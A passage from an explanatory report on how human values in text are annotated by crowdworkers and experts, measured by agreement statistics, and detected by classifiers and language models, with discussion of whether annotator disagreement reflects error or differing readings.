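The ValuesML project used specialists instead of paid crowdworkers. Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values, from fields including psychology, political science and economics. Between May 2023 and April 2024, the annotators labelled texts in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. The dataset has 74,231 sentences from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos. The organisers chose articles that seemed likely to express values, so the dataset doesn't show how often values appear in ordinary news.

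Even experts needed training. They read a guide to Schwartz's 19 values and practised on flashcards at four levels of increasing difficulty. Each card had a sentence and several possible values. They then all annotated the same speech by the president of the European Commission and discussed their results. During the project, the leaders of the language groups met every week to settle difficult cases and added their decisions to the guidelines.

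Annotators highlighted any passage in an article that expressed a value. They chose the value from the list of 19 and marked it as attained, constrained or undecided. An article about rising crime, for example, would usually present security as constrained. Annotators marked most values as attained more often than constrained, partly because the guidelines favoured "attained" in ambiguous cases. Security was the exception, probably because political news is full of threats.

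Annotators could give a passage several values if all were clearly present. In unclear cases, their training encouraged them to look for one dominant value. This was the value the text expressed most directly, rather than one it only implied or one that would follow as a further consequence. Scharfbillig and colleagues gave this guidance to make the labels more consistent and to stop annotators from finding too many values. Most sentences ended up with one value or none.

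Across all languages, alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values. When the team merged these into Schwartz's original ten, it rose to 0.546.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha for 19 values | Alpha for 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.680 | 0.696 |
| French | 6 | 0.656 | 0.685 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.609 | 0.610 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.533 | 0.557 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
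| Dutch | 4 | 0.380 | 0.411 |
| English | 10 | 0.371 | 0.409 |
| German | 10 | 0.340 | 0.367 |
| All | 66 | 0.486 | 0.546 |

Researchers often treat an agreement score of 0.667 as the minimum for reliable labels. Only the Greek group reached this for the 19 values, and only the Greek and French groups did for the ten. The German and English groups had the most annotators and the lowest agreement, perhaps because large groups find it harder to develop a shared approach, although the Dutch group had only four annotators and did little better. The groups also read different articles, so we can't tell from the table whether the Greek annotators were more consistent or had easier texts.

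Using ten values instead of 19 increased agreement only a little. Most of the disagreement was therefore between values that remain separate on the shorter list, rather than over fine distinctions such as whether a text concerns personal or societal security.

### The school bus

These alphas measure agreement on only part of the experts' task. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared two annotators' choices only where the passages they had highlighted shared at least half of their words. If one annotator highlighted a sentence and the other saw no value in it, the disagreement didn't count. If one expert highlighted ten passages, and a colleague highlighted only five of them but gave those five the same labels as the first expert, alpha would be 1, even though the colleague saw no value in the other five.

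The rule is reasonable, because two people rarely highlight exactly the same words. Requiring an exact match would have left about half as many pairs to compare and changed alpha by only about 0.02. But the published figure is a narrower measure than it seems, because it reflects only how often experts choose the same value once both have found one in roughly the same place. If all 19 values were equally common, an alpha of 0.486 would mean that they chose the same value about 51% of the time.

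Experts can disagree about which value a statement expresses, as two annotators did with an article about American school buses. The government had allowed states to stop testing new drivers on their knowledge of engine parts. Both annotators highlighted this change and labelled it "conformity: rules". Both also highlighted a statement that the change would put more qualified drivers behind the wheel to get children to school safely, but one labelled it "universalism: concern" and the other "security: societal".

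Universalism and security can both involve protecting people. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the web page for the competition, distinguishes them by motive. Universalism applies if the motive is empathy, helping the vulnerable or universal justice, while security applies if the motive is to prevent danger or preserve stability. The school-bus statement fits both, because children are vulnerable and bus crashes are dangerous. The speaker's motive isn't clear from the statement, so the rule can't determine which value applies.

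The annotators also highlighted different amounts of text. The one who chose universalism marked 15 words about getting children to school. The one who chose security also marked the start of the sentence, which says that states can now focus on the tests that are "critical to safety". Those words make the sentence sound more like an attempt to prevent accidents. Perhaps the two annotators would have agreed if they had marked the same words. The shorter passage makes up 15 of the longer one's 29 words, or 52%. If the team measured overlap against the longer passage, the overlap was only just large enough for the disagreement to be counted.

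Forcing people to name one main value can also make them seem further apart than they are. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, human annotators chose the main value of texts on which two language models had already agreed. At least one of the two annotators picked the same value as the models for 95% of the texts, but both did so for only 61%. When only one did, the other may often have noticed that value too but thought a different one more important, and a single choice doesn't show whether that happened.

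### From two experts to one label

Of the ValuesML texts, 82% had two expert annotators and another 12% had only one. If two annotators highlighted the same passage and gave it the same label, that label went straight into the dataset. If they differed, one of 21 curators, also values experts, consulted the guidelines and earlier decisions, then chose a label, adjusted the passage or deleted the annotation. Fifteen of the curators had also worked as annotators, but none curated their own annotations.

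The organisers also looked for inconsistencies between languages. Software translated the highlighted passages into English and grouped those with similar wording, and the language leaders reviewed groups with conflicting labels. These conflicts can be difficult to judge. The published example includes a Greek passage saying that the Turkish president's closeness to Vladimir Putin is part of his game, which annotators labelled as power, and a German passage about Turkey's wish to bring the Russian and Ukrainian leaders together, which they labelled as tolerance. The passages mention some of the same people but make different points, so both labels could be right.

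Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that curation may favour the curators' interpretations over real variation between annotators. They describe their approach as partly perspectivist, because the guidelines left annotators some freedom in ambiguous cases. But the curators removed most of that variation from the final labels.

They did, however, examine whether the annotators' own value priorities affected their labels, which the crowd projects had ignored. They found only weak and unsystematic associations. Epstein and colleagues, by contrast, found a link for some values among ordinary readers. Training may have taught the experts to set their own values aside, or the study may have been too small to detect an effect, since each language had at most ten annotators.

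Labels with only moderate agreement can still be useful for studying large numbers of texts. When Scharfbillig and colleagues used software trained on the dataset to label party manifestos, the results were mostly what political scientists would expect. For example, conservative parties emphasised tradition most, and green parties emphasised nature. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in averages like these, but they remain a problem for someone who wants to know why two people read one argument differently.

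### What each method keeps

| | Crowd datasets | ValuesML |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One short argument | Sentences in an article or manifesto |
| Annotators | 27 selected crowdworkers in the US | 66 values researchers |
| Task | Say yes or no to 54 values | Highlight passages and choose from 19 values |
| Typical result | About four values per argument | One value or none per sentence |
| Attained or constrained? | Not recorded | Recorded |
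| How disagreements end | MACE decides, with some expert review | A curator decides |
| Annotators' own values | Not recorded | Analysed separately |
| Annotators' verdicts on the text | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The similar average alphas for the crowd (0.49) and the experts (0.486) don't show that expertise makes no difference, because they were calculated differently. A crowdworker's yes counts as a disagreement if nobody else confirms it, while an expert's highlighted passage is left out if nobody else marked it. The experts' alpha would probably be lower if it included those passages. But the experts labelled long news articles, which may be harder to label than the crowd's one-sentence arguments. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' alphas were only about 0.1 higher than those of non-experts. They think experts are still worthwhile because their labels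 follow Schwartz's theory more closely.

The two methods would probably label the multi-party argument very differently. Crowd annotators answer a question about every value, so they can record Alice's universalism, Bob's achievement and any other value that might justify the argument. An expert would look for the value that the text expresses most directly. That is probably self-direction of thought or stimulation, because the stated benefit is "new and fresh ideas" and the text doesn't mention equal opportunities or effective government. The expert would therefore probably reject both Alice's reading and Bob's as too indirect.

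That would make the labels more consistent, and it may be the better choice for measuring which values politicians openly appeal to. But Alice and Bob differ in what they add to the text. If annotators have to ignore such additions, they can agree more often without understanding the argument any more similarly.

The datasets also differ in whether other researchers can see each annotator's choices. The individual crowdworkers' answers still exist, and Homayounirad and colleagues used them to study disagreement that the official labels don't show. The main label file for the 2024 competition has one row per sentence and two columns per value, one for attained and one for constrained. It has no column for who chose which value, so in the school-bus case it can't show that one expert saw concern for children and another saw concern for public safety. According to *Touché24-ValueEval* (2024),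 the dataset's online record, researchers must apply for access because the texts may be under copyright.

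## How well do language models assign the labels?

Labelling by hand is too slow to cover more than a small sample of what people argue about, so labelling every disputed post requires software. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, mention a study that used a classifier to label more than six million Reddit posts and compare the values of different communities. At the crowdworkers' average speed of two minutes and 40 seconds per argument, having three annotators check each of six million texts for all 54 values would take about 800,000 person-hours.

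Computer scientists treat the task as multi-label classification. For each text, the program marks every value on the list as present or absent, and it can mark several as present or none. Most programs first give each value a probability, then mark as present those above a threshold such as 0.5. Researchers calculate an F1 score for each value and average them to get macro-F1, so rare values count as much as common ones. In the 2024 test data, humility appears in 31 of 14,569 sentences and societal security in 1,151, but each makes up one nineteenth of the final score.

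### The competitions

Kiesel and colleagues published the first scores with their 2022 dataset. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, by continuing its training on labelled arguments. Its average F1 was 0.25 for the 54 values and 0.34 for the 20 categories. Categories are easier to assign because they are more common than single values, and because a model that confuses two values in the same category still gets the category right.

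The first ValueEval competition, in 2023, used the 20 categories and attracted 39 teams. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) reports best scores of 0.87 for nature and above 0.70 for three other categories, but no team scored more than 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. Vocabulary may be part of the reason, since arguments about nature tend to mention animals or pollution, while people can appeal to humility without using words typical of it.

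The winning entry, Adam Smith, was an ensemble that combined the predictions of several models. Zhu, Xie and colleagues report in *EAVIT* (2025) that its average F1 was 0.56. Visitors to Webis' *ValueEval'23 Demo* can try a three-model version on their own arguments.

In the 2024 competition, teams labelled single sentences from the ValuesML articles and manifestos, in nine languages or in English translation. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024), in *Human Value Detection (ValueEval)*, call this "much harder than last year". The winner scored 0.39 and the runner-up 0.35, both with multilingual models applied to the original texts. The best entries that used the English translation scored 0.28. GPT-4o, given instructions but no labelled examples, scored 0.25, barely more than a fine-tuned BERT (0.24), though it was the best at detecting humility. Assigning every label to every sentence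 would score 0.06.

The winning score fell from 0.56 to 0.39 because the task changed, so the drop doesn't show that the software got worse. The crowd annotators found about four values in each American argument, while the experts' labels average 0.58 values per sentence, and about half the sentences have none. A program therefore has fewer examples to learn from and more chances to assign a value that isn't there.

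The 2024 competition also asked teams to say whether each value was attained or constrained, but Kiesel and colleagues note that most teams ignored this part. Yeste and Rosso merged the two categories in their later studies, losing a distinction that can separate the two sides of a dispute.

### EAVIT

Zhu and colleagues greatly improved on the 2023 winner with EAVIT, a method that combines two language models. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) first labels each argument five times, with slightly varying answers. EAVIT accepts the values that appear in nearly every answer and rejects those that appear in almost none. It then sends the uncertain ones, about three of the 20 categories on average, to GPT-4o with their definitions.

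When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT models all 20 definitions at once, the models tended to assign values from the beginning and end of the list. One advantage of EAVIT is that its prompts are about a fifth as long.

On the 2023 test arguments, EAVIT scored 0.69. The fine-tuned Llama model alone scored 0.57, and GPT-4o scored between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on the prompt. To train the Llama model, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about 8,000 extra examples, many for rare values, and explain every value label in the training data.

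GPT-4o-mini wrote these explanations to justify labels that MACE had already merged. They can be mistaken for the annotators' own reasons, which were never written down. If the official label for the multi-party argument is achievement, GPT-4o-mini will explain why the argument is about achievement. The task doesn't require it to explain why Alice chose universalism.

### Good scores and wrong counts

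In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on 44,758 sentences from the 2024 data in English translation. It scored 0.282 with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.317 with a threshold chosen to maximise F1. Combining three versions of the model raised the score to 0.335.

A model with a better F1 score can still assign values more or less often than the experts did. With a threshold of 0.5, the combined model assigned values 39% less often than the experts, and with the threshold that maximised F1 it assigned them 28% more often. Yeste and Rosso then set a separate threshold for each value, so that the model would assign it about as often as the experts had in a sample. This brought the total to within 1% of the experts' total and left F1 almost unchanged.

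Even when the total is right, mistakes can make two groups of texts look more alike than they are. Suppose a value appears in 14% of the posts that readers dispute and 6% of the posts they agree on. A classifier finds half of the posts that express the value and wrongly labels 5% of the posts that don't. It would then label 11.3% of the disputed posts and 7.7% of the others, which shrinks the gap from 8 percentage points to 3.6.

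- **Disputed posts:** 0.5 × 14% + 0.05 × 86% = 11.3%
- **Other posts:** 0.5 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 7.7%

The real difference is 8 percentage points, but the measured difference is only 3.6. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, the general rule is:

measured difference = real difference × (share of real cases found − share of other texts wrongly labelled)

Yeste and Rosso use the same figures to compare manifestos with news. In their data, differences between languages shrank by about 40% even with the adjusted thresholds. Worse, error rates can vary between groups. Their model wrongly assigned universalism: concern to 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, but to only 2.8% of such news sentences. The experts assigned stimulation more often in manifestos than in news, but Gemma-2-9B, a small language model given a few examples, did the opposite. If disputed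 and undisputed posts seem to appeal to much the same values, the classifier's mistakes may therefore be the reason.

### Context, size and definitions

A sentence taken out of an article can be hard to interpret. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested whether models do better with more of the article, with more parameters, or with notes about the values. They wrote 58 short notes with definitions, advice for annotators and contrasts between similar values. For each sentence, software selected the two notes closest to it in meaning. They trained the two DeBERTa models on the labelled sentences, but gave the three larger models only instructions and definitions.

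| Model | Parameters | Sentence | Sentence and notes | Article | Article and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 184 million | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large | 435 million | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

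The article helped the trained models but not the others, and the notes helped all five. To find out why the notes helped, Yeste and Rosso replaced the selected notes with random ones. Gemma then gained little or nothing, so its gains had depended on notes relevant to the sentence. The smaller DeBERTa, retrained with random notes, still reached 0.311 with the article. It had probably learned what the values meant from repeated training on the same 58 notes.

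DeBERTa had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same teams of annotators whose labels it had to predict, while Yeste and Rosso gave the larger models no labelled examples. The table therefore doesn't show that small models are better than large ones at recognising values. The larger models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Extra information can also mislead a model. In one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its standard of living. DeBERTa labelled this sentence benevolence: caring when given nothing else, but switched to the official label, societal security, when it also received the article and notes about that value. The same notes led it to add societal security to another sentence, in which a commissioner admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. That sentence's only official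 label was conformity: rules, so the addition counted as a mistake, though a human reader could easily have made it.

### Near misses and distant mistakes

Confusing two neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle is usually less serious than confusing opposites. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tested 21 language models on 1,000 Russian texts. For each text, the models ranked the three most likely of Schwartz's ten values. The main results exclude one model because it often gave unusable answers. The other 20 put the official value first 68.3% of the time and in the top three 89.2%. The most accurate, Gemma-4-26B, put it first for 85.9% of the texts.

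Of the models' wrong first choices, 50.9% were next to the official value on the circle. The researchers estimated that this figure would have been 24.4% if each model had still chosen some values more often than others but otherwise made mistakes at random. Only 6.4% of the wrong choices were opposite the official value. The rest were in between, as when one model labelled 41% of the achievement texts as self-direction.

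Many of the confusions between neighbours went mainly in one direction:

| Official value | Value chosen instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

These near misses can still matter to someone studying disagreement. A model that labels universalism as benevolence may make a demand for equal access look like a call for charity, and some people who approve of charity would oppose the demand. Neighbouring values can also belong to different higher-order values, as when security falls under conservation and power under self-enhancement. More than half of the mistakes (55.5%) confused values from different higher-order values, so merging the ten values into these four groups would not remove them.

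Researchers have tried to use the structure of Schwartz's theory to prevent mistakes. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso had a program choose higher-order values first and then consider only the values within them. This did not reliably improve the results. If the program chooses the wrong higher-order value, it can no longer choose the right value.

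They tried a gentler approach in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026). The program considers several possible sets of labels for each sentence and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = evidence for each label + bonus for neighbouring values − penalty for opposite values

The method can still choose two opposite values if the evidence for both is strong. It changed the labels of only about 2.5% of sentences and raised F1 only from 0.293 to 0.294. The labels fit Schwartz's circle slightly better by a measure that Yeste and Rosso devised. Putting the values in a random order produced almost no such improvement, but that isn't surprising, because the measure itself uses Schwartz's order.

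By their count, about 51% of the wrong labels were opposite to every correct value and only 19% were close to one. This seems to contradict the Russian results, but the definition probably explains much of the difference. About half of the sentences have no correct value, so any label on them technically counts as opposite to every correct value.

One sentence whose labels changed was about political parties nearing a compromise on regulation but not on raising the retirement age for women. The classifier had labelled it "power: dominance", "benevolence: dependability" and "universalism: concern". The new method removed the last two, which left only the official label and raised the score. But a reader could reasonably think that a dispute about women's retirement age involves equality, and therefore universalism, even though universalism is far from power on the circle.

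### The ceiling set by merged labels

If the official label for the multi-party argument is achievement alone, a program that shares Alice's reading of it loses marks when scored against the merged labels. A program with a perfect score would leave her reading out.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Kiesel and colleagues' alpha implied that each of two annotators would agree with only about 53% of the other's yes labels, so a program that copied one of them exactly would have an F1 of about 0.53 when scored against the other. This isn't a strict upper limit for ValueEval, because merged labels are more stable than one person's answers and a program can learn to predict them. But it can do so without learning how any particular annotator interprets an argument.

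Yeste and Rosso point out that the curators of the expert labels kept only the dominant values in each sentence, so some of the models' labels that count as false may be secondary values that the curators removed. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe sentences about maintaining order that their models labelled as both "societal security" and "conformity: rules", while the expert labels sometimes included only one. Programs also have to match each language team's labelling habits. The French and English teams found values in about 30% of sentences and the Hebrew team in 86%, probably because the teams had different standards as well as different articles.

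In the Russian study, two language models set the official values. The human annotators chose the official value 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma-4-26B did. Gemma may just label texts more like those two models do, so the result doesn't show that it labels them better than people. The published averages imply that the 20 models chose the official value about half the time even on the 5% of texts where neither human did.

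Differences in how people read the texts don't explain most of the models' mistakes, though. The same averages imply that the models chose the official value for about 71% of the texts on which both humans had chosen it, and for about 65% of the rest. The gap would be much larger if the models had made mistakes mainly on texts where people saw different values.

Better models could correct many of these mistakes without revealing why people disagree. A model trained on the merged labels can't learn which arguments divided the annotators, because those labels don't record it. Researchers can avoid this by training models on each annotator's own answers, if the dataset still has them.

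## When annotators see different values, is it error or a different reading?

Training a model on each annotator's own answers is worthwhile only if the differences between those answers mean something. When Bob ticked achievement for the multi-party argument and Alice didn't, he may have clicked the wrong box or confused achievement with a similar value. The argument may be so vague that both were guessing, or they may have understood it differently, each for a good reason.

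Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. This distinction doesn't separate valid readings from mistakes, because an annotator who always confuses achievement with power is making a systematic mistake that a model could learn to predict. Researchers therefore need several kinds of evidence. They can ask the same annotator to label a text again, ask for a reason, or look for patterns across many texts.

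| Cause | If asked again | If asked why | Across many texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Can't defend the label | No pattern |
| Confusing similar values | Repeats it or switches between the two | Gives a reason that fits the other value | Keeps mixing up the same values |
| Vague text | May change the answer | Can defend more than one answer | Many people waver over the same texts |
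| Different reading | Gives the same answer | Gives a reason that others accept | Reads similar texts in a similar way |

### Asking the same person again

Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported such a check.

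They then ran their own experiment with 50 texts for each of four tasks. American crowdworkers judged whether a text was offensive, whether it was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to anything. Two weeks later they labelled the same texts again. The sixteen people who finished both rounds repeated their earlier answers only 74.2% of the time, and even the most consistent person did so only 81.5% of the time.

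| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Comparing the two columns gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose each annotator has some fixed probability of saying yes to a given text and answers afresh each time. Then, averaged over annotators:

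disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × variance of that probability across annotators

If every annotator had a 50% chance of ticking achievement for the multi-party argument each time they were asked, two annotators would disagree 50% of the time, and one annotator asked twice would change their answer just as often. The difference between those two rates is zero because everyone reads the argument the same way. If instead half the annotators always ticked achievement and the other half never did, two annotators picked at random would still disagree 50% of the time, but no annotator would ever change their answer.

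In the experiment, two annotators disagreed 33.3% of the time, and the same annotator gave a different answer on a second attempt 25.8% of the time. On these figures, lasting differences between people account for less than a quarter of the disagreement. They may account for even less, because some annotators probably remembered their first answers. However, the team chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, the sample was only sixteen people, and none of the tasks involved values.

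Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures to sort individual texts. If annotators disagree with one another but not with themselves, the disagreement should reflect different views. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators are careless. The team placed 14.5% of the texts in the first group and 36.5% in the second. As a check, two researchers read the texts and judged which were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgments had no significant relationship with the two measures. But the researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, so it's unclear whether the method or the check was at fault.

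Individual annotators are more consistent in some tasks. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of language-model responses on five-point scales. When they saw a pair again much later, in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. But the correlation between different people's ratings of meaning was 0.445, so their disagreement can't have come mainly from individuals changing their minds.

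Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as exchange or disruption. The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in much the same places each time (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73), but their labels often changed (kappas of 0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented the seven functions and could hardly have misunderstood the instructions.

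Some of the changes look like confusion between similar categories. When the expert relabelled a passage in one myth, the new label was that of an adjacent passage 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Language models showed the same tendency, so Shvets attributes it to the list of functions, in which adjacent stages of a conflict are easy to confuse. The myths had only one human reader, however, so they show that such confusion can happen, but not how common it is. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle could be just as easy to confuse. The annotators in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* could consult definitions and examples of the ten values throughout, yet pairs of them chose different values for more than a third of the texts.

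People may also change their answers because they have come to understand the task better. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated a set of texts twice. Their original ratings correlated only weakly, but their new ratings had a correlation of 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either person's old and new ratings. Perhaps they had come to use the scale in the same way. If so, much of their earlier disagreement was about what the scale meant, and the changes to their ratings were an improvement.

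### Asking for reasons

A repeated answer may still be a mistake, so some researchers ask annotators to justify their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues developed a two-round procedure for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the first round, annotators label each item and explain every label. In the second, they judge whether each explanation, including their own, supports its label. Different labels with valid explanations count as legitimate variation, and a label with an invalid explanation counts as an error. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) reports that the four *VariErr NLI* annotators produced 1,933 labels with explanations for about 500 items.

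The same procedure could work for values. Alice might write that a multi-party system gives supporters of small parties an equal chance to be heard. Bob could accept this as a reason for universalism even though he hadn't thought of it. Judging their own explanations in a second round also gives people a chance to notice their slips. But people can invent a plausible reason for a careless click, and a group of judges may reject a sound reason because it is unfamiliar.

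Annotators' reasons can show that they don't really disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their differences and sorted them into errors, compatible answers and differences in interpretation. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from interpretations that the annotators accepted as valid even when they didn't share them.

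Compatible answers are probably common in value annotation too. Touché's instructions encouraged annotators to choose only a few values, so Alice may have stopped after universalism but been willing to accept achievement if Bob had suggested it. The dataset records a no for achievement, as if she had considered and rejected it.

Another approach is to ask annotators to highlight the words that influenced them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators called hate speech and others called merely offensive. In 58.2% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, more than half of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators probably hadn't misread the post, since they based different labels on much of the same evidence. But the overlap doesn't rule out every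 kind of error. Two people will probably both highlight an obvious slur in a short post, even if one of them then clicks the wrong label.

Agreement can also be misleading. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13% of the dataset, people gave the same label but understood the text differently. Two annotators could both tick universalism for the multi-party argument, one thinking of fairness to small parties and the other of fairness to ethnic minorities, and no measure of agreement would detect the difference.

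Linguists had previously classified the likely causes of disagreement over sentences of this kind. When the researchers in the same study classified the causes again using the annotators' own explanations, agreement between the two sets of classifications was low, with an alpha of 0.30. The reasons that Homayounirad and colleagues suggest for Alice's and Bob's labels could be just as inaccurate.

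A confident answer doesn't show that a reading is stable, either. Annotators in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) could choose several labels if they were unsure, but 83% of their responses contained only one. The study attributes much of the variation to differences between individuals rather than to each individual's uncertainty. Yet Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed 27% of their answers on the same kind of task, so someone can be sure of one answer and just as sure of a different one two weeks later.

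Epstein and colleagues gave their annotators an optional comment box, and the comments contain the most revealing reasons for the value labels themselves. One post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator saw caring and dependability, and wrote that "it's important to thank those who inspire us". Another saw achievement, and wrote that the post was about the player's success. A second post warned of a solar storm. One annotator saw concern for others in the decision to share the news, while another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature.

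In each pair, the annotators attended to different parts of the same post, and each label fits the part that the annotator had in mind. Neither pair seems to have made a slip or confused two definitions. Alice and Bob are meant to illustrate this kind of difference, but here the annotators wrote the reasons themselves. However, Epstein and colleagues chose these two posts as case studies, so the posts don't show how much disagreement arises this way.

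### Predicting which arguments will divide people

Homayounirad and colleagues used the Touché annotators' individual answers to predict which arguments would divide people. From the 39 annotators, they selected the four who had labelled the most arguments in common, and from the 20 value categories they selected eight, including achievement, personal security and universalism: concern. They counted an argument as "subjective" for a value if the four annotators did not all agree on that value.

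Under this definition, one mistaken click is enough for an argument to count as subjective. Suppose all four annotators believe an argument has nothing to do with achievement, but each clicks the wrong answer 5% of the time. At least one of them will click the wrong answer on 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5% of such arguments.

The team tried two approaches, using BERT and the newer Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. In the indirect approach, a program predicted each annotator's labels and reported a disagreement whenever the predictions differed. In the direct approach, it learned from arguments already marked as subjective or not, without information about who had labelled them.

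| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect: one BERT model per annotator | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Indirect: one BERT model told who is labelling | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Indirect: one Llama model told who is labelling | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Indirect: shared BERT model, separate output per annotator | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Direct: BERT | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Direct: Llama | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
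| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The indirect approach is difficult because mistakes accumulate. If a program predicts each of four annotators correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only 52% of the time. So when all four annotators said no, it would report a false disagreement almost half the time. Some annotators were also very hard to predict. For universalism: concern, the models trained on individual annotators had F1 scores between 0 and 0.39.

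Even so, the indirect approach probably isn't worse than random guessing, though the table suggests it is. Homayounirad and colleagues never state whether F1 measures success at finding the disputed arguments or the undisputed ones. Their formal definition codes agreement as 1, which would normally mean that F1 measures success at finding undisputed arguments. But the indirect approach scores higher on values with more disputes, as it would if F1 measured success at finding disputed arguments. If F1 measured success at finding undisputed ones, the scores would also probably have been much higher, because agreement is more common.

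The team also seems to have tested the two approaches on different mixtures of arguments. For the direct approach, they balanced the classes by using software to paraphrase arguments from the rarer one. They couldn't do this for the indirect approach, because each argument had labels for several values. It's unclear from the appendix whether they also balanced the test arguments for the direct approach, but the random baseline suggests that they did. Random guessing has a precision equal to the share of the test set that belongs to the target class. That precision is close to 0.53 for every value, even though annotators disagreed far more about some values than others.

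The indirect approach is very unlikely to have used the same balanced test. Its best BERT version had a precision of 0.23 for benevolence: dependability. If about half the test arguments had been disputed, flagging arguments at random would have given a precision of about 0.5, more than twice as high. Disputes over this value were probably rare in the arguments used to test the indirect models.

The scores depend heavily on the share of disputed arguments in the test set. If only a quarter were disputed, random guessing would have an F1 of 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33, slightly below the best indirect score. The direct Llama model's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 14% of undisputed arguments in an evenly divided test set. With the same error rates and only a quarter of arguments disputed, its F1 would fall from 0.80 to about 0.69. The direct approach would still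 be clearly better, but by less than in the published results.

Llama could also have benefited from the style of the paraphrases. The software rewrote only arguments from the rarer class, so a model might learn to recognise that style instead of learning what divides people. Llama scored highest on the values with the fewest disputes, which would have needed the most paraphrases. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have relied too much on simple examples and missed subtler disputes. A test using only the original arguments would help to decide between these explanations.

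Even a perfect prediction that annotators will differ wouldn't explain why. The direct model takes the text as input and learns which texts tend to produce mixed answers. A text may do so because it is vague, because it falls between two definitions, or because people with different priorities read it differently, but the model's prediction is the same in each case. If it predicted a dispute about achievement in the multi-party argument, that wouldn't show whether Bob had noticed something Alice missed or had read too much into the text.

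Homayounirad and colleagues propose using the predictions to decide which arguments need more annotators, or where the moderator of a public debate should ask people what they mean. Neither use requires knowing in advance why annotators disagree.

They also suggest that people disagree more about achievement because it depends on personal goals, and less about universalism because it rests on widely shared principles. Their own appendix partly undermines this explanation, since agreement on both values falls in the same "fair" range after correcting for chance. Universalism may have caused fewer disputes only because annotators ticked it less often.

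### Do people see the values they hold?

Epstein and colleagues knew much more about their annotators. They asked 1,079 Americans to rate 5,211 posts from X for all 19 Schwartz values, on a scale from 0 (not expressed at all) to 6 (strongly expressed). Each person rated 30 posts, and a median of six people rated each post. Before starting, everyone practised on four posts with clear answers and then had to get at least two of four test questions right. This should have removed some people who didn't understand the task.

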